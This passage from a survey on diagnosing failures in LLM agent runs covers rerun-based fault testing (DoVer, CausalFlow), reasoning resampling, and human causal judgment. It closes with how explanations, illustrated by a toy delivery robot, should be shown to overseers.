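An investigator can test a suspected step by changing it and rerunning the agents from that point. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues added this check to a method that had only read the record, and its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain may be small partly because answers are scored against the steps that experts named. If a rerun shows that the experts named the wrong step, a method that follows this evidence gets a lower score.

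Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by counting repaired runs instead of matching labels. Their tool, DoVer, divides a run into attempts and suggests a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the agents from the saved state three times. If at least two of these reruns succeed, DoVer marks the suggested fault as confirmed. If the agents carried out the change but still made little or no progress, it marks the fault as refuted.

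DoVer was tested on new failures, collected using the questions behind Who&When's long runs. Of 171 suspicions, DoVer confirmed 27, partly confirmed 8 and refuted 31. The other 105 were inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. About 18% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 49% on a set of maths problems.

One refuted suspicion was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told it to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. The researchers gave it a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files. DoVer could then repair three runs that it could not repair before. The agent had lacked an ability those runs needed, which no choice of failing step would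 have shown.

A successful rerun is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that have the agents revise their work at the end of the run, and neither of those two methods rescued any of 26 failed runs. This shows the value of intervening earlier, but not how often an unedited rerun from the same point would have succeeded.

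A failed rerun can also mislead. If DoVer made the delivery robot charge, the robot would get stuck at the door, and DoVer might count the suspicion about the charger as refuted. But DoVer also measures progress through up to five milestones, and if reaching the door were one of them, it would count the suspicion as partly confirmed. Recording how far each run got helps to distinguish a wrong suspicion from a correct one where a backup cause makes the rerun fail too.

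CausalFlow, the repair method that relied on a prediction for most of its successes, uses a simpler test. It tries three replacements for each step and gives the step a score of 1 if any of them leads to success. Bonagiri and colleagues cite Halpern and Pearl as inspiration, but they hold no other facts fixed, so this is the but-for test with three attempts. Suppose the robot tosses a new coin at the key in each replay. If we make it charge, the chance that at least one of three replays succeeds is 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8, so the step at the charger will probably score 1. If the key comes first, the step at the key will probably score 1 instead.

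The model that wrote the replacement steps also received the correct answer to the question, with an instruction not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one set of web-search questions, where the overall rate was only 21.9%. Some of those repairs may therefore have worked because the answer leaked into the new step, which would make them weak evidence that the old step caused the failure.

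A high repair rate isn't evidence of a good diagnosis. On programming tasks, a method that asked the model to criticise and rewrite its answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. That method made larger changes and didn't look for the step responsible for the failure.

Methods that change one step at a time can also miss redundant causes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CAR, which detects such causes by rerunning the agent and using Shapley values. CAR would show that the robot's two omissions are redundant, but it would still blame them equally.

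### When does failure become likely?

Agents rarely reach a point where failure is certain, so *Before the Fall* uses probabilities instead. It replays an agent many times from different points in a failed run and compares

P(failure | the run up to step t) − P(failure | the start)

The aim is to find the shortest opening part of the run after which failure is clearly more likely than at the start. In tests with small models on tasks such as managing calendars and refunds, 13 of 25 failed runs had such a point. In 5, the agent was likely to fail from the beginning, so no later step was to blame. The other 7 gave unstable results when replayed.

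The unstable runs matter because most of the methods above would have named a step in them anyway. In another 50 runs, the researchers had disturbed the agent's evidence, memory or instructions to its tools. Only 7 of these had a clear point at which failure became likely, and 23 were unstable. Even with a planted fault, replaying the run often won't show that the fault made the difference between success and failure.

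For the coin-tossing robot, this measure blames whichever stop comes first, just as a plot of its value would.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

The same approach can test a single sentence in the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. An investigator removes the sentence, has the model continue from that point many times, and compares the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence. This is difficult because the model may write the same thing again later.

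Suppose an agent has to add up some invoices in euros. Early in its reasoning it writes "The prices are in dollars", and it gives the wrong total. Every continuation that keeps this sentence fails. We remove the sentence and sample 100 new continuations. In 80 of them, the agent makes the same claim a few sentences later and gets the total wrong. In the other 20, it never makes the claim, and it gets the total right in 18.

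Removing the early sentence raises the success rate only from 0% to 18% because this is a case of preemption. Without that sentence, the model can make the same claim later, just as the assassin would have poisoned the water at a second chance. In the original run, the early sentence led to the mistake, and no later sentence made the claim. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold the absence of a later claim fixed. Removing the early sentence would then probably have prevented the failure, so there is a good case for calling it a cause.

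The success rate is 90% in the 20 continuations without the claim, but the claim's absence may not be the reason, since those continuations may differ in other ways. For example, the model may have responded to a euro sign in them, which would have helped regardless of what it had written earlier. A better test is to resample any sentence that makes the claim until the model writes something else. Someone then has to decide what counts as the same claim, since "convert from USD" makes the same assumption in different words.

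When an investigator removes an action and reruns the agent, the agent may take the same action later. Before ruling out a file deletion as a cause of the failure, the investigator needs to check whether the agent deleted the file again later in the rerun.

A model can also rely on an assumption without writing it down, in which case removing sentences would not remove the assumption. In the invoice example, two continuations gave the wrong total without mentioning dollars. The errors may be unrelated slips in arithmetic, or the model may have converted the prices without writing out the conversion.

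## What should a human overseer be shown?

An investigation of a failed run can turn up several causes, a backup cause and a set of probabilities. The overseer is unlikely to remember all of that and may settle on a single cause. Psychologists call this *causal selection*. It follows regular patterns, some of which could lead an overseer to the wrong step.

### How people pick one cause from many

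*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) tested how timing and rule-breaking affect whom people choose as the cause of an outcome. Each participant read one of 18 short stories about Alice and Zoe, two employees of a company where nobody knows that the central computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Alice and Zoe both log in, and the email goes out. In some stories, Zoe breaks a company rule that only Alice may log in during the morning. The rule exists so that someone is always free to answer the phone. Across all 18 stories, 1,283 people answered a question about who caused the outcome.

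| Story | Who caused the email? |
|---|---|
| Both log in at 9:00, no rule | both 81.5% |
| One logs in at 9:00 and the other at 9:30, no rule | the later one 43.9%, both 39.5% |
| Both log in at 9:00, Zoe breaks the rule | Zoe 80.4%, both 12.0% |
| Zoe logs in first and breaks the rule, Alice follows at 9:30 | Zoe 62.7%, both 20.6%, Alice 14.7% |

Each login passes the but-for test in all four stories, and the rule is unrelated to emails. But most people named only Zoe when she broke the rule, even when she logged in first.

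If the delivery robot's instructions mentioned only the key, an overseer might therefore blame that omission, although it played no part in the failure. The experiment can't show how likely this is, because both logins did contribute to the email.

The harm also affected people's answers. When the two logins deleted important customer emails and nobody had broken a rule, 43.2% said neither woman was the cause, compared with 11.1% when the result was a harmless email. People may be reluctant to name a cause when nobody could have foreseen the damage.

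People do not always prefer later events. Reuter and colleagues describe a theory that people choose the event that most raised the probability of the outcome. In a row of falling dominoes, that is the first push, but when several family members each feed a fish that dies from overfeeding, it is the last meal. Like the advantage, this rule would select the coin-tossing robot's charger only because it comes first. Other experiments have also found that people favour the earlier of two events when either would have been enough.

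People also tend to choose human actions over physical events as causes, and deliberate actions over accidental ones. If a technician appears in the record of a failure, an overseer may therefore give the technician's part more weight than the battery's.

Failures that build up slowly raise a different problem, because people may judge gradual causes differently from abrupt ones. In *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events*, Cheung, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 109 people to rate two causes of the same outcome, one gradual and one abrupt, on a scale from 1 to 7. For bad outcomes, the abrupt cause got higher ratings in stories about the environment (5.45 against 4.53) and finance (5.31 against 4.90). In stories about physical health, the gradual cause got higher ratings, especially for good outcomes (6.00 against 4.21).

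The abrupt cause had also usually come last, so a second study with 164 people varied the order in the finance stories. Participants now tended to rate the more recent cause higher, though the difference was not significant in either order. But when they wrote down what could have gone differently, they mentioned the abrupt cause more often in both orders. The odds of mentioning it were 3.9 times those of mentioning the gradual cause when the abrupt cause came last, and 2.1 times when it came first. Cheung and colleagues suggest that one large change is easier to imagine than many small ones. If the late robot had met one strong gust of wind as well as wasting ten steps, an overseer might think of the gust first. But the health results show that this isn't a general rule, and none of the stories involved an AI agent.

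Many of these patterns fit the idea that people judge causes by imagining alternatives. When one ball knocks another through a gate, for example, people's judgments about whether the first ball caused this depend on whether the second would have gone through anyway. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of events in which the same thing happened but the outcome without the cause would have been different. Participants' causal judgments differed greatly within the pairs, and a model based only on what actually happened predicted them less well than the counterfactual model did.

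According to *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), imagining an alternative requires a mental model of the world and the ability to change something in it and work out what follows. An overseer who doesn't know about the locked door at step 10 has the wrong mental model of the route, and will conclude that charging would have saved the delivery. The explanation has to mention the door because the robot never reached it, so the log of the run doesn't record it.

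### What people like and what helps them

Most user studies of agent explanations measure how satisfied people are, how well they predict what the agent will do, or both. For an overseer, prediction is more useful than satisfaction, and being able to correct the agent would be even more useful.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2019) tested causal explanations on 120 people who watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers drew a causal graph by hand, which showed, for example, that barracks affect the number of soldiers and that soldiers affect how many enemy buildings the agent destroys. A program used the agent's experience to learn the equations relating these quantities. Participants could ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it had not taken another, and the answer traced the action through the graph to the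 agent's goals.

They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned eight points.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Names a variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

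The causal explanations clearly helped people predict the agent's actions, though they still made many mistakes. Participants also rated these explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the ones that named one variable. But the people given causal explanations didn't report understanding the agent significantly better than the other groups did, or trusting it significantly more. A study that measured only whether people felt they understood the agent would have missed the improvement in their predictions.

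*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this work to chains in which one action makes a later one possible. The researchers had 30 people write 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour. Many mentioned a later action, for example that the agent built barracks in order to train soldiers. The new explanations therefore also give the later action that the current one is meant to enable.

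In the main study, 90 people each saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In two, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they had to build something together with the agent and were asked what they themselves should do next.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal, with the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | about 50% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
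| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Adding the later action significantly increased the share of correct answers over ordinary causal explanations only in the joint task. People also liked the new explanations more in that task. For example, 42% gave them the top rating for helping them understand, compared with 19% for ordinary causal explanations. In the rescue scenario, the ratings were almost the same.

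The joint task comes closest to what an overseer does, because participants had to choose an action rather than just predict one, but it didn't involve finding or repairing a fault. This kind of explanation could still help with the delivery robot, because it would link taking the key at step 4 to opening the door at step 10. An overseer who knew what the key was for would be less likely to forget it after fixing the charger.

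Another approach is to summarise an agent's behaviour by showing a few important moments from it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 study of one such method, HIGHLIGHTS, in which participants preferred the summaries to explanations of the full policy. Their confidence didn't always match how well they assessed the agent.

### A language model that questions a simulator

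AXIS creates explanations by letting a language model run its own counterfactual tests. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tried it on simulated self-driving cars in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a particular moment. It reads the result of each query before making the next, for up to ten rounds, and then writes an explanation.

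In one scene, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right, so the second car moves to the left lane. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 explained that the first car had created space. With AXIS, it correctly explained that the second car changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

The researchers compared explanations with and without AXIS for five language models in ten scenes. Each pair in the table gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure for the model with AXIS.

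| Language model | Preference (1 to 5) | Perceived correctness (1 to 5) | Car's goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | | | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86, 2.50 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69, 3.49 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81, 2.36 | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19, 3.15 | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
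| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33, 3.37 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improved perceived correctness by at least 7.7%. (The scores in the table imply gains of about 7% to 21%.) But another language model, Claude 3.5, gave all the ratings and made all the predictions in this evaluation, with no human participants. It judged correctness by comparing each explanation with one the researchers had written.

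AXIS also had an advantage in the comparison. It drafts an explanation after every round, and the researchers used the draft with the best combined score for preference and correctness. A real user would not have these scores when choosing a draft. The smallest gains in correctness were also about as large as the standard errors.

The results suggest that a highly rated explanation may not be useful. DeepSeek-R1's explanations with AXIS had the second-highest correctness score, yet Claude predicted the car's behaviour slightly worse with them than with no explanation. Llama's explanations had the lowest preference score but greatly improved Claude's predictions of the next action. Gyevnár and colleagues found that Claude often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which people might find superfluous. They also suggest that long explanations confused Claude, and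 they recommend a study with people.

AXIS did worse in scenes with irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. The language models mostly ignored the irrational behaviour and never tested what would happen if a driver acted irrationally. This seriously limits AXIS's use for explaining failures, which often begin when something behaves unexpectedly.

For the delivery robot, AXIS could test what happens if the robot charges, and the simulator would show it getting stuck at the door. This gives the language model more information than a score would, because it shows that the robot still fails, but for a different reason. However, the model's explanation to the overseer might not include this.

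### Five ways to explain the same failure

Suppose the robot skipped both the charger and the key, and its battery died at step 8. The overseer could get any of the following.

| Format | What it might show | The question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the last frame | the low-battery light in bright colours | What in this image affected the network's output? | everything before step 8, and anything outside the image |
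| Ranked list of steps | charger −1/2, key −1/2 | How much would changing each step have helped, on average? | which omission stopped the robot, and that neither repair works alone |
| Timeline | passed the charger at step 2, so the battery died at step 8 | What produced this failure? | the missing key |
| Smallest set of changes | charge at step 2 and take the key at step 4 | What would have prevented any failure? | which omission stopped the robot |
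| Statement about the whole run | the robot made neither of the stops it needed | What was wrong with its behaviour overall? | when and how the failure happened |

The heatmap is the least useful here. By step 8, nothing the network does can save the delivery, and the charger is six steps behind. A heatmap would be more useful if the robot had seen the charger at step 2 and mistaken it for something else, but the overseer would have to know to look at that frame.

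The scores in the ranked list depend on the method. The table uses Shapley values with a baseline that stops at both places. The advantage, which training methods use, would give scores of −1/4 and 0 if the robot tosses its coins. An overseer who sees only the numbers can't tell that the two lists measure different things.

A timeline can include the missing key if it has a second branch for what would have happened had the battery not died. A solid line could run from the charger to the dead battery, and a dotted line from the missing key to the locked door at step 10. The overseer would then see both what stopped the robot and what would have stopped it otherwise. This works for one or two backup causes but would be hard to read with ten.

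For the robot that wasted ten steps when it had only three to spare, the statement about the whole run works best, because it can give both numbers in one sentence. If the wasted steps came from a habit of stopping at shadows, the sentence should mention the habit too, since that is what an engineer would change.

The smallest set of changes can include something that nobody could have done. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, give an example in which an alarm sounds but the person in charge has too little time to respond. If H means that the person stops the system, A that the alarm sounds and T that there is enough time, the equations are:

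- H = A and T
- the bad outcome = not H

The smallest change that prevents the outcome is setting H to 1, meaning that the person stops the system. But T was 0, so the person didn't have enough time to do that. Chakraborty and colleagues propose counting an alternative only if someone could have carried it out through a sequence of steps with the information, authority and resources they had. In this case, the explanation should identify whatever made the time too short, such as a slow interface or a late warning. This is especially important when the overseer is one of the people who might be blamed.

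### Is one step enough?

A single named step is easy to remember and act on, and it also affects what people expect next time. *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, a study of the 2020 US presidential election, points out that "Biden won the election because he won in Pennsylvania" lets a listener infer that Pennsylvania might be decisive again. An overseer who hears that the robot failed because it skipped the charger may likewise infer that charging will decide the next delivery. If the robot always skips the key as well, a robot repaired only to charge will still fail every time.

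The mistake is harder to notice with the coin-tossing robot. It finishes a quarter of its deliveries, and making it charge every time raises this to half. The overseer would see the success rate double and might take the remaining failures for bad luck.

One theory of causal selection suggests why people might stop at one step. The *counterfactual effect size model*, which *Causal Judgment in the Wild* used to predict people's judgments about the election, measures a cause's importance by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across the possibilities that people imagine. Suppose an overseer imagines many runs with new coin tosses:

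| Explanation | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| It failed because it skipped the charger | 0.58 |
| It failed because it skipped the key | 0.58 |
| It failed because it skipped both | 0.33 |
| It succeeded because it charged | 0.58 |
| It succeeded because it charged and took the key | 1 |

Skipping both has a low correlation with failure because the robot also fails when it skips only one. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer to explain the failure with a single omission, even though the repair has to address both. The model ranks events that already count as causes, so it isn't meant to rule out the key. It also predicts that people will find the pair much more natural when explaining a success, so an overseer may get a better idea of what to repair from "it needed to charge and take the key" than from a list of what the robot did wrong.

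There is good evidence that people can treat a combination as a cause in its own right. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, showed 356 people a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three boxes and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of a coloured ball was 5%, 50% or 95%, depending on the box. The player drew three coloured balls and won.

Participants gave the 5% and 95% boxes about the same rating as individual causes. But they rated the 50% and 95% boxes together as a better explanation than the 5% and 50% boxes together. If they had added or averaged their ratings of single boxes, they would have rated the two pairs about equally. Naming two steps therefore doesn't have to overload an overseer. However, the game had no preemption, so the study doesn't show whether people would distinguish the step that stopped the robot from one that would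 otherwise have stopped it later.

More detail isn't always better. In Madumal and colleagues' study, the detailed causal explanations did no better than the simpler ones, and their advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant. A short explanation can still cover both of the robot's omissions:

*The battery died at step 8 because the robot didn't charge at step 2. If it had charged, it would have got stuck at the door at step 10, because it hadn't taken the key at step 4. It needed to do both.*

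The first sentence gives the cause of this failure, the second gives the backup cause, and the third gives the repair. Keeping only the first sentence would save little reading time and could lead to the next delivery failing too. The full list of contingencies and scores can go on a second page for anyone who wants to check the result.

### Showing the comparison and the uncertainty

An explanation also depends on choices the overseer can't see, such as the baseline policy, which can change every score in a ranked list. A short line above the list could state the baseline, such as "Compared with a robot that always stops at both places." In Madumal and colleagues' study, participants could choose a comparison by asking why the agent had not taken a particular action. That seems a natural way to let people set a baseline, but the study didn't test how much it contributed to their better predictions.

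People may understand a baseline better after watching it. Konuk and colleagues had participants play ten rounds of their game before judging other players' rounds, and the participants' judgments reflected how likely each box was to give a coloured ball. An overseer could similarly watch a few runs of the baseline robot before reading the scores. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because drawing balls from boxes is much simpler than following an agent's policy.

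The contingency can be explained more simply than its formal definition suggests. For the robot, an overseer could read "if the door hadn't been a problem, charging would have saved the delivery". Someone might remember only the second half, so the sentence should come with a reminder that the door was locked and the robot had no key.

Uncertainty is harder to present. In the sepsis simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated that a different treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. This estimate depends on an assumption about chance that no data could test, but an overseer could easily read it as a measured success rate. If the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions, showing a range is more honest.

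Marking the source of each part of a timeline would also help. The log records that the robot passed the charger and that its battery died. A simulation might show that a charged robot would have reached the door. Whether the coin-tossing robot would still have skipped the key after charging depends on an assumption about the coin. If the timeline used a different line style for each source, an overseer could see which part of the explanation to question first.

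None of the user studies above asked people to repair an agent or gave them a probability or range for what would have happened, so the studies can't show whether overseers would use such estimates well. A more direct test would show overseers the same failed runs in different formats, let them choose a repair, and count how many later runs succeed. For the delivery robot, this test would quickly distinguish explanations that mention the key from those that don't.
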